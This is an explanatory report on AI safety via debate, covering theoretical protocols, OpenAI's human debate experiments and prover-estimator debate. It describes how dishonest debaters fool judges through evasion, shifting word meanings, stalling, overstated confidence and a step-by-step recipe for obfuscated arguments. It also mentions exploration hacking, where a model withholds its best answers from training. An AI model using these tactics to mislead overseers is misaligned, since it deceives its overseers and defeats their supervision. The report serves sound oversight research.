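Doubly-efficient debate solves this by having the debaters generate the chance events together. At each step, Alice states the probability that the event happens. Each debater then picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, and the event happens if the result is no greater than Alice's probability. For example, if Alice says a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum of 1.43 becomes 0.43, so the coin lands heads. The result is random as long as one debater chooses at random, so Alice can't produce a thousand heads by herself. To keep the numbers secret, the protocol uses cross-examination, in which a debater questions a separate copy of its opponent.

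Alice can still lie about the probability. If she does, Bob stops the debate, and the judge tests that one figure by taking many samples.

The same method handles disagreement among people. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and gives Alice a plan for reviewing the published studies, which includes leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice rejects a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree that it has such a flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise Bob wins. In an extension of the protocol, Alice also writes the plan and has to justify it step by step.

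Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long task. Suppose a contract passes only if raters approve every one of its 1,000 clauses. If they approve each clause 99.9 percent of the time, the contract passes 37 percent of the time. If that rate falls to 99.8 percent, the contract passes only 14 percent of the time. A change of 0.1 percentage points in each judgement therefore changes the result by 23 points. The theorem requires a limit, K, on how much a task can magnify such changes, and in this example K must be more than 230. Asking several raters about each clause and taking the majority would help if most raters clearly lean one way.

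The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol reduces the judge's work only if K is well below the square root of T. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. A proof designed to keep that number down could probably reduce it a great deal. But the amount of human judgement in the theorem is "constant" only in that it doesn't grow with the length of the task.

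Developers would keep running this kind of debate after training, but without human judges. They would trust Alice's output unless Bob objected. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, the trained model can give its opening answer without a debate.

The main problems debate can't settle are those whose solutions have no explanation short enough for a person to check. An AI system might solve such a problem quickly and still be unable to explain its solution in terms a person could follow. The theorem also assumes that debaters can predict human answers very accurately. It allows for random disagreement among raters, but not for questions that most people get wrong. Slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* list handling these questions as future work, because debaters could deliberately steer towards them.

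### How little of the debate the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's work in bits, the zeros and ones that make up the question and the transcript. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly.

Suppose the lamp panel has a million gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, Bob needs 20 bits to name the gate. The judge reads those 20 bits, the output Alice gave for the gate and the values of its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. An "and" gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1, so if Alice wrote 1 for the output when one input was 0, Bob wins.

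A circuit with s gates needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. Doubling the number of gates adds only one bit, so a circuit with a billion gates would need at most 33.

The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning. In any debate that a polynomial-time judge could decide by reading the whole transcript, Alice can also write out every step of the computation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. The judge then checks just that step. Since the computation has polynomial size, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length n, written O(log n).

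Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads only O(log n) bits of a debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-sized table of advice for each question length. The judge can't read many fewer bits than this, because a judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each according to the earlier ones, can reach only about a million places across all possible debates. If the answer may depend on any of a million input bits, the judge needs to read about 20. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most about three bits.

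Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries regardless of the problem's complexity. This goes further than their theorem, whose upper bound depends on the size of the judge's computation. If that computation takes n³ gates for an n-bit input, a million-bit input takes 10¹⁸ gates and the bound is 63 bits, which is still very little for the judge to read.

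However, the definition leaves out most of the work a debate would take. Alice has to write a million values so that the judge doesn't have to read them, and there is no limit on the work either debater does to find its moves. The definition also ignores how hard each bit is to understand. The judge in the lamp example knows what every gate does, but nobody has a circuit diagram of a human judge or a complete account of how a language model reaches a verdict. Without one, Alice can't write out the judge's reasoning in steps that Bob could challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens with opaque judges, with debaters of limited computing power, and with questions that call for human values.

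### When the judge has limited patience

The debaters in these proofs can make claims about large parts of a problem, such as the state of a process halfway through. Kovařík and Carey studied what happens when debaters can only reveal individual facts. In their feature debates, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a number calculated from some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N.

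The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each possible world is, updates them correctly on every feature the debaters reveal, and ends with an estimate of the answer. The debater whose answer is closer to this estimate wins, by a margin that depends on how much closer it is. Neither debater can lie about a feature, because the judge could check it.

If the answer depends on at most N features, where N is the number each debater can reveal, the correct answer wins. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, so neither gains by giving a wrong answer.

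This can fail with just one more relevant feature. Suppose each debater may reveal two features, and the question is whether an odd number of three coins show heads. Together they have enough turns to reveal all three coins. But if Alice reveals two, Bob can spend his turns on irrelevant features, and the judge will still think odd and even are equally likely. Both debaters therefore do best by answering 50 percent, although they know whether the number is odd. A debater who told the truth would lose to one who said 50 percent.

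If the judge expects heads to be rare, the same kind of question can make his opinion swing back and forth. Each time a debater reveals another head, he changes his mind about whether the total number of heads is odd, and he is confident every time because he doesn't expect any more. A debater can also stall by revealing an apparent problem that its opponent must use a turn to explain away.

The three-coin failure comes from limits on what the debaters may say. If Alice could state whether each half of a row of coins had an odd number of heads, the debaters could keep halving the row until they disagreed about a single coin, as they did with the primes. Kovařík and Carey think that letting debaters make high-level claims, and holding them to those claims, is probably critical to debate's success. Their model applies best where the judge can rely only on revealed facts, such as quotations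 from a text he can't see.

Debate does somewhat better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Each debater then reveals the strongest evidence for its own side, and the judge's error depends on the evidence that neither reveals. But this can still mislead the judge badly. Suppose he starts at even odds and each debater can reveal four facts. Alice has four strong facts, each of which doubles the odds that she is right. Bob has thirty weak ones, each of which reduces those odds by about 13 percent. After eight facts, the judge's odds are about nine to one in favour of Alice. If he had seen all thirty-four, they would have been about four to one in favour of Bob.

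Kovařík and Carey also suggest that a debate probably isn't tracking the truth if swapping the order in which the debaters speak greatly changes their rewards.

### Certifying an answer is not the same as learning it

All these results are about whether an honest debater has a winning strategy when the debaters know the judge's rules. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that this leaves out training, because a model may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. In their setting, the judge's rules determine the right answers, so debaters who knew those rules exactly would have no answers left to learn.

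They also doubt that AI's main advantage over people will be computing power. They think AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, more likely succeeded by learning regularities in the proteins that nature produces than by solving the hardest versions of a computational problem. If so, theories of debate should address what models can learn from a judge.

Lechner and colleagues study a version of debate in which a new question arrives in each round. Alice proposes an answer, she and Bob argue, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The debaters know only that the judge belongs to some set of possible judges, and nobody tells them the right answer. The researchers count how many wrong answers Alice proposes over time.

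The proofs first show that the way developers score the debaters matters. In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and Alice can support her answer with either of two arguments. One argument makes the judge give the right answer whatever Bob says. With the other, the verdict depends on Bob's reply. If Alice starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, Bob can defeat her, but he may instead give a reply that lets her win. She then has no reason to change, and the pair can repeat the same mistake forever. This has a one-in-four chance of happening if Alice makes her first choice at random.

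Bob might let Alice win if he cares only about how many rounds he could lose in the worst case. In the worst case, Alice is always right and has an unbeatable argument, so he loses every round whatever he does, and no strategy looks better than any other. Lechner and colleagues propose scoring him on regret instead, which counts only losses he could have avoided. Bob then has to object whenever an objection would work, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5.

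Even with this change, competing debaters can do worse than cooperating ones. In another example, the debaters know the right answer to every question but one. If they work together, they make at most one mistake. When they compete, Alice can't learn which of two arguments will persuade the judge on each new question, so even her best strategy may lose half the debates. The scoring rule limits only her losses, so half the rounds can still end in wrong answers. The example is artificial, but it disproves the claim that competition is always the best way to learn from a judge.

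The result about judges' mistakes is more worrying. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, then in some cases any learner will make a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner eventually sees the right answers, the number of mistakes is k plus a term that grows more slowly, so the learner's error rate approaches that of its feedback. With debate, a judge who is wrong 1 percent of the time could produce a model that is wrong several times as often, however long it trains.

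These are worst cases, in which the environment picks the most damaging questions and errors. A language model also starts with a lot of knowledge about how people judge arguments. Doubly-efficient debate assumes this knowledge is nearly complete, while Lechner and colleagues assume the debaters know only a set of possible judges. Real training lies somewhere between these two assumptions, at a point not specified in either theory.

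### From perfect players to real ones

The PSPACE theorem assumes perfect play, so we can infer little from it about how debaters who make mistakes will perform. Suppose a lie survives only if Bob chooses the wrong half at some point in 20 halvings. If he has a 95 percent chance of choosing correctly each time, he exposes the lie in only 36 percent of debates. At 99 percent he exposes it in 82 percent, and at 99.9 percent in 98 percent. Protocols in which Bob has to point to only one error avoid this problem, but he then has to find the error in the full transcript.

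Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to perfect play would still try to be honest, even if they sometimes missed arguments. They admitted that this was "far from a solid argument". Training might not even keep debaters close to perfect play. Once both debaters became honest, they might forget how to expose lies because they no longer encountered any, and a debater that went back to lying could then win for a while.

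A model might also not be trying to win. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best answers so that training never reinforces them. A theorem about the best strategy doesn't apply to a debater that deliberately avoids that strategy. AISI considers all current debate protocols insufficient in some way, including the newer prover-estimator debate, in which one side estimates probabilities. The agenda's open problems also include systematic human error and debaters with limited computing power.

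The theorems are still useful for designing debates. They can show that a set of rules lets a liar win even against a perfect opponent, in which case better training won't help. They have also produced techniques, such as generating random numbers jointly, that developers could try with real models. A positive result is weaker evidence, because it applies only if the question, the debaters and the judge all meet its conditions.

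Developers usually won't know in advance whether a question meets the proofs' conditions. AISI points out that if a problem has no perfect answer, the current theorems allow a debate to output anything. It therefore wants a formal definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that a protocol could at least guarantee the model's best guess.

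## How dishonest debaters win: evasion, ambiguity and flaws no one can find

The proofs show what perfect players could settle, but not what happens when a clever person tries to win with a wrong answer. A team at OpenAI tested this with people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains why human experts are a useful stand-in for advanced AI. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers looked to a layperson would encourage lazy and incorrect answers. A game that got honest answers from experts despite such a judge might also work on an AI system that knows more than its supervisors.

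### Physics puzzles before lay judges

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that test concepts more than mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water, and the meltwater weighs as much as the ice did. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team had also tried questions about texts that the judge could see only in quotations, but preferred physics because it made judges deal with unfamiliar concepts. A question about Slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what the toy does, but nobody could easily explain why.

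Workers hired online made poor judges, partly because they didn't pay attention. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 report on the project, Barnes and Christiano describe a screening test for judges. They accepted people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges could follow an argument but probably didn't already know the answer.

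The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes. They set the target high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage rather than a small statistical edge. Free-form debates didn't work reliably even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

The team gave up statistical comparisons with a baseline so they could improve the game quickly. They ran some debates, looked at how the dishonest side had won, changed the rules and tried again. Barnes told AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this. The work is therefore good evidence that certain tactics exist, but weak evidence of how often they would succeed.

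### Evasion and misleading framing

In the free-form version, debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The honest debater was supposed to challenge the weakest part of the other side's case, but the dishonest debater often avoided discussing it. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest side understood the question but asked what "varying" meant, then added a question of its own. Judges lost track of which points each side had answered, and both debaters ended up repeating their most persuasive material.

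A more careful reader wouldn't necessarily do better. As Barnes pointed out on AXRP, if two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a layperson can't tell which accusation to pursue.

The team responded by dividing the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims, then write objections to each other's claims. A debater who receives an objection must either challenge it or accept it as part of their own argument. The next round covers only one of the challenged objections. The judge decides the last round, and the winner of that round wins the whole debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

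Both debaters write at the same time because whoever sets the terms of the discussion has an advantage. Dishonest debaters often broke a problem down incorrectly and then made true claims that led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who spent their turns attacking these arguments did worse than those who built their own case.

This tactic is harder to answer when each round of a debate examines just one claim from the round before. Suppose Alice, the dishonest debater throughout this section, says that an ice cube with a bubble takes up more room than its meltwater will, and that melting empties the space the cube filled below the surface. She concludes that the water level falls. Her two premises are true, so Bob can't refute either of them. Her mistake is to ignore the meltwater, which exactly fills the space. To solve this problem, the team added a question to every round about which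 answer that round's claims support. Bob can choose to debate that question and explain why Alice's claims are misleading.

The judge also compares two answers instead of deciding whether a claim is true. Some claims are hard to call true or false, such as "the king of France is bald" when France has no king. But Barnes told AXRP that asking for the "better" answer lets debaters argue about the consequences of the verdict. A debater might tell the judge that something terrible will happen to them if they choose the other side. The team had assumed judges would follow their instructions.

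### Words that change their meaning

Once debaters had to commit to short claims, the dishonest ones began to exploit ambiguous words. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. This argument has two steps:

1. The iceberg's displacement increases.
2. If its displacement increases, the water spills over.

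If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the first step is true but the second doesn't follow. If it means the ice and the air together, the second step is reasonable but the first is false. When Bob disputes the first step, Alice says she meant only the ice, and when he disputes the second, she says she meant the ice and the air. A claim and its support were limited to 250 characters in total, which left little room to explain the switch. The judge couldn't simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters are also ambiguous when they have to be brief.

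The team addressed this with cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Alice when she makes a statement, and Bob can later ask the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy has no information about which step he plans to attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. Bob can ask several times. If the answers agree, he attacks whichever step that meaning makes false; otherwise, he shows the judge the contradiction.

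In theory, cross-examination also extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions. Without it, debaters can't split a process in half if a description of its state is too long for the judge to read. Alice has to describe the halfway point loosely, and her description may be consistent with both halves even though no exact state is. With cross-examination, Bob can ask a saved copy of Alice for any single digit of the state, so she has to settle on one complete state in advance or risk contradicting herself.

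Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debates only approximated this rule. One substitute was to replay part of the debate when an answer surprised the other side, but this worked only if both players acted in good faith. The team also worried about how the rule would affect training. A dishonest model would do best if its answers were consistent across its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues think this version of the game has no equilibrium. If so, the usual argument for self-play, which depends on what happens at equilibrium, would not apply.

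### Stalling and false certainty

If the rules choose which disagreement the next round will pursue at random between the debaters' preferences, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question and prevent the debate from reaching anything the judge can check. Even a draw would suit the dishonest side, since a method that usually ends in a draw can't be used for supervision.

The team therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If neither wants to, the debate ends. If both do, one of them is chosen at random. Suppose a win is worth one point and each choice takes away 0.02. Bob knows where Alice's mistake is, so he can give up 0.2 points for ten choices, expose the mistake and recover the points by winning. Alice can also give up points to choose topics, but if Bob hasn't made a mistake, she will never find one that lets her recover them.

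Debaters can also cheat by exaggerating probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. Bob says 98 percent, while Alice says 99.99 percent. If the judge favours whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, Alice wins 98 percent of the time.

A proper scoring rule prevents this because debaters get their highest expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. One common version gives each debater the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. Alice scores about 0.02 more than Bob when the claim is true, but about 5.3 less when it is false. Over 100 similar claims, she would gain about 2 points on the true ones and lose about 10.6 on the false ones. This only works if training rewards the debaters' average score rather than the number of debates they win.

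Claims can also depend on each other. Suppose Alice's case needs both A and B to be true. Bob knows that one of them must be false, but not which. If he gives each a 50 percent chance of being true, the judge may multiply the two and conclude that Alice has a 25 percent chance of being right. The rules therefore let Bob say that A has a 50 percent chance, and that B has no chance if A is true.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

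Most of these rules assume that Bob knows what is wrong with Alice's argument and only needs a fair chance to show it. The team found an exception when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Playing the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water squirts farther from one pipe. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

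In what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and a small number of mistakes make the argument invalid. But neither debater knows where the mistakes are, and the argument is so long that they are unlikely to find one by searching. Each step may be clear, and the opposing debater can honestly say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

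For example, suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, the chance of finding the false one is 2 percent. The judge would have to check 500 steps for an even chance. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help either if Bob has to guess which half contains the mistake. In a 1,024-step argument, he would need ten correct guesses in a row to reach it, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

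The prime-counting game worked because Bob knew the true count for every range. Barnes and colleagues describe what happens when debaters can count exactly only in small ranges and must estimate in larger ones. Suppose Alice claims eight more primes than there are. Each time she divides the range, she splits the extra primes so that both halves look equally plausible. Once she has divided it into 1,024 small blocks, at most eight contain an error. If Bob has to guess at every division, he will reach one of those blocks less than 1 percent of the time.

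Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, an enormous number made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. Bob correctly says that it does. He runs a test for primes and gives a proof that the test works, which has two steps:

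1. A certain lemma is true.
2. If the lemma is true, the test always identifies non-primes correctly.

Alice says that there are no such factors. She chooses a number X and also gives two steps:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

She chooses X so that the two steps seem about equally likely to be false. Bob knows that at least one is wrong, but if he could always tell which, he could use the same method to find the factors. He can only say that his own proof is good, so hers must contain a mistake, and Alice can say the same about his. If they keep dividing their arguments into smaller steps, the judge will find that all of Bob's steps and almost all of Alice's are correct.

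Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. If Alice can't find a mistake in his proof, that is good evidence that there isn't one, whereas his failure to find the factors gives the judge very little evidence. The judge could also check the whole proof. They worry more about arguments in which the honest and dishonest sides look more alike, and note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

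### How to build an obfuscated argument

Alice doesn't need to know any cryptography, or even whether her answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that assuming it would help your case even if it is false.
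4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Defend each of these points in the same way.

After many repetitions, Alice is either defending something true or has many false claims that she can treat as true. With enough of these, she can easily support a false answer.

Formal logic shows why this hides the mistake so well. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement, F. She chooses a statement A that has a 50 percent chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, an "if–then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "if A, then F" is false when A is true, and true otherwise. Exactly one of Alice's two claims is therefore false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true.

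She then defends each claim with two more. To defend A, she chooses another uncertain statement, B. Her first new claim is "if B, then A", and her second is "if my first new claim is true, then A is true". Both are true if A is true, but if A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. She can defend "if A, then F" in the same way, using a new uncertain statement instead of B. Each round therefore doubles the number of claims without changing how many are false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

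The team wrote similar arguments for puzzles about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. At the early branches of these arguments, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and the only easy way to find it was to check every step.

### What the judge sees

Bob may also need a long argument to defend a correct answer. Alice can then say that it contains a mistake, although she can't say where. If the judge checks 20 of Bob's 1,000 steps, all of them will be correct. But an argument of the same length from Alice, with one false step, would have a 98 percent chance of passing the same check. A judge who started at even odds and found no mistakes should therefore be only 50.5 percent confident that the argument is sound.

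Barnes and Christiano considered several ways to tell the two situations apart. For example, the judge might look for arguments that seem contrived, since an obfuscated argument isn't the real reason a debater believes something. But honest debaters often have to give arguments that aren't their real reasons too. An expert may reach an answer through intuition and mental shortcuts, but in a debate they must justify each shortcut or write out the longer argument it replaces.

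If judges instead distrusted every long argument that depends on each step being correct, they would distrust some honest arguments too. When the team wrote out honest arguments for two of the puzzles, each had about 30 points before even half of it had been expanded. The largest disagreement about any of the final points was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent confidence, and judges often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side. Few people can reliably tell 96 percent confidence from 99 percent, but the difference matters in a long argument. If an argument has 30 independent steps and each has a 99 percent chance of being correct, there is a 74 percent chance that they all are. At 96 percent per step, the chance is only 29 percent.

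Bob's best defence would be to show that Alice would have found any mistake in his argument. But sometimes she wouldn't have, and sometimes Bob doesn't know whether she would. Even if he does know, it may be only from experience that he can't explain to the judge. Barnes told AXRP that in a debate about mechanics, she might be suspicious of a complicated argument about forces because arguments about energy are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which kinds of argument were reasonable.

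*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the theory, suggests testing Alice directly. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has factors in a certain range. If she confidently gives the wrong answer, he can show that she claims to know things she doesn't. But Bob can't always create a similar problem with a known solution, and the post gives examples where creating one would be as hard as the original task.

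### What limited debaters can establish

The NEXP result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can do only a feasible amount of computation, people can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify. Debate can then settle only problems in MA (Merlin–Arthur), the class in which a single untrusted adviser writes out a proof and a judge checks it using random choices, with a small chance of error. MA is much like NP with randomness added, and most theorists believe it is far smaller than PSPACE.

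This removes much of the reason for having a debate. If there is enough computing power to check every step, developers could ask both debaters to write out their full arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human judge look for mistakes. A reader of the 2020 report suggested a similar design, in which each debater writes a complete argument at the start and the other quotes from it. The reply was that this is close to how people might run debate in practice, but works only for arguments short enough to write down.

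Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation because Alice writes out every step and Bob can compare her steps with his own. An argument that a machine can write out in full could still be far too long for a person to read, so debate might remain useful. Obfuscation becomes a problem again when an AI system reaches an answer by shortcuts and the version people could follow is too long even for a machine to write out.

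Suppose a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a person would take another 1,000. A full explanation would have a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice would write only her 1,000 steps, Bob would dispute one, and she would explain that one, for a total of 2,000. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that Alice can fill her list with claims that neither debater can assess. If one is false, Bob doesn't know which to dispute, and he would have to check the million steps to find it.

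Random checks can be enough, however, when an argument can survive a few mistakes. Suppose a conclusion is wrong only if at least 100 of the 1,000 steps supporting it are false. If it is wrong, checking 20 steps at random would find a false one about 88 percent of the time. Later protocols use this, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) allows arguments to be more fragile in exchange for more computation.

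Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this short or this robust. They think experts are often right to be 90 percent confident in an answer, but can much less often write a step-by-step argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson.

### How common the problem is

The evidence from 2020 is weaker than later descriptions suggest. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which proposes a protocol against the problem, says the problem "emerged naturally" in the earlier work and is likely to arise in some settings. The pipe debate supports this to some extent, since Barnes wasn't trying to hide a flaw from herself. But the team wrote most of the other examples on purpose. Barnes told AXRP that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters can do this, and that other people shouldn't necessarily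 be convinced. The team had looked over a number of such arguments and thought that someone could get good at producing them with practice. A reader asked whether they had given the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and was told that they hadn't done so systematically.

Tests on people might also underestimate the problem because, according to the same answer, humans may not be naturally good at this strategy, while machine-learning models might be.

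Readers of the 2024 post discussed how often such arguments would be possible. One pointed out that Alice has to spread the chance of error over many steps without contradicting herself, which is easy with prime factors but may be difficult in many other subjects. The judge might be able to tell when it is difficult. The same reader was less sure about claims that rest on what a model has learned from many examples.

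A reply argued that weaker versions of the problem are common. When the task is to find the best of something, Alice can usually offer her best answer so far while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. But in most such cases Bob can win if he has more time or computing power. Developers could therefore run the debate twice, giving a different side more resources each time, and see whether the verdict changes. This wouldn't work for factoring, where a little more effort gets Bob no closer to an answer. The discussion didn't settle the important question of how many real problems are like factoring.

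Recent training experiments have mostly run into simpler failures. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained models to debate mathematics problems, initially with no word limit for the critic. Its criticisms became much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained models with about a billion parameters, very small by current standards, on a protocol designed to prevent obfuscation. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in their opponents or stopped producing useful information. Neither result shows that models had learned to hide a flaw in a long argument.

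This is weak reassurance, because a debater who can win by writing more has no reason to construct a thousand-step argument. Barnes and Christiano similarly noticed that obfuscated arguments were less obviously useful to people in free-form debates, where dishonest debaters could already win by being vague or changing the subject. Guan and Hou also used questions about stories, as many later experiments with human judges did, and a debater can often settle a dispute about a story by pointing to a passage. A better test would use problems that require long chains of reasoning, and rules strict enough to stop the easier tricks. In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still described the problem as an area of active research.

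## Debates in which one side estimates probabilities

An honest debater loses to obfuscated arguments because the rules require him to point to a false step that he can't find. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras released in June 2025, he only has to say how likely each step is to be true. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater knows where the flaw is, she can't do this reliably, and Bob wins.

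### The rules

The game in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* goes as follows.

1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob estimates the probability that it is. Alice gets a small opening reward, which is larger on average the closer his estimate is to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim, taking account of the answers to the ones before it.
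4. The judge checks whether the new estimates fit Bob's estimate for the original claim. Alice gains points if they differ in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, a person decides whether it is true. Alice gains points if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction.

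Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Each round counts for several times as much as the one before, so if Alice exposes a lie late, Bob should still lose more than he saved by telling it.

### One faulty function out of ten

Suppose Alice has written a program with ten functions, and it works only if every function is correct. She and her opponent, Bob, can tell from the way the program crashes that exactly one function is faulty, but neither knows which, and the judge has time to test only one. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten.

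Suppose the opening reward is worth up to 0.01 points, the consistency check up to 0.1 and the final test up to 1. Alice claims that the program works. Bob gives this a probability of zero, so she gets no opening reward. He then says that one of the ten functions is faulty and that each is equally likely to be the faulty one, so each has a 90 percent chance of being correct. A program with one faulty function can't work, so his estimates are consistent and Alice gains nothing from the consistency check.

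She now picks a function and says that 90 percent is too low. She gains 0.1 points if the function is correct, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is faulty. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she said that 90 percent was too high. If she had admitted at the start that the program was broken, she would have agreed with Bob and received 0.01 points. Honesty therefore scores slightly better than lying, even though Bob never found the fault.

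Bob has to make each estimate depend on the earlier answers because his doubts are connected. If he gave every function a separate 90 percent chance, the ten estimates would imply a 35 percent chance that the program works. Alice could then score points by showing that this contradicts his original estimate of zero.

The example also assumes that Alice doesn't know where the fault is. If she did, she could pick that function, say that 90 percent was too high, and gain 0.9 points by exposing her own mistake. A reader asked about this case on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, where Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) had summarized the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Irving replied that the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows. That is plausible if they are copies of one model and Bob can read Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is a stronger or very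 different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

Now suppose the program works, Alice says so, and Bob is the liar. How much he loses by lying depends on the kind of argument Alice gives.

She might offer three independent sets of tests, all of which the program passes, and say that the program works if it passes at least two. Or she might argue that each of the program's 1,000 functions is correct. Bob can accept her claim, reject it while accepting the support for it, or reject it and lower his other estimates just enough to be consistent with rejecting it.

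| Bob's choice | Alice's gain with three sets of tests | Alice's gain with 1,000 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the claim | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reject the claim, accept its support | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reject the claim and lower the other estimates to match | 0.67 | 0.001 |

With three sets of tests, Bob can justify his rejection only by saying that the program fails two of them. If he doesn't say which two, his estimates give the program a one in three chance of passing each set. The judge checks one set, finds that the program passes, and Bob loses 0.67 points, so he does best by telling the truth.

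With 1,000 functions, Bob can say that one is faulty but he doesn't know which. That claim gives each function a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, so Alice gains only 0.001 points when the judge tests one. Bob therefore loses less by lying than he would by telling the truth. A bigger jump in points between rounds would fix this example, but it would also shrink the opening reward. If each round were worth 100 times the one before, Alice's reward for a true answer would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, which might be too small to have much effect on training.

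An argument is stable if small errors in the estimates for its subclaims can produce only a small error in the conclusion. Researchers use ρ for the largest factor by which an error can grow. ρ is 1.5 for the three sets of tests and 1,000 for the 1,000 functions.

Completeness depends on stability, but soundness doesn't. Without a stable argument, an honest Alice may be unable to win with a true claim, and she also has to know the right answer to every subclaim. Bob can still beat a false claim on average, however delicate or obfuscated Alice's argument is. The protocol rejects delicate arguments whether their conclusions are true or false, because it can't distinguish the two cases. In the 1,000-function example, a lying Bob gives exactly the estimates that an honest Bob would give if one function were faulty.

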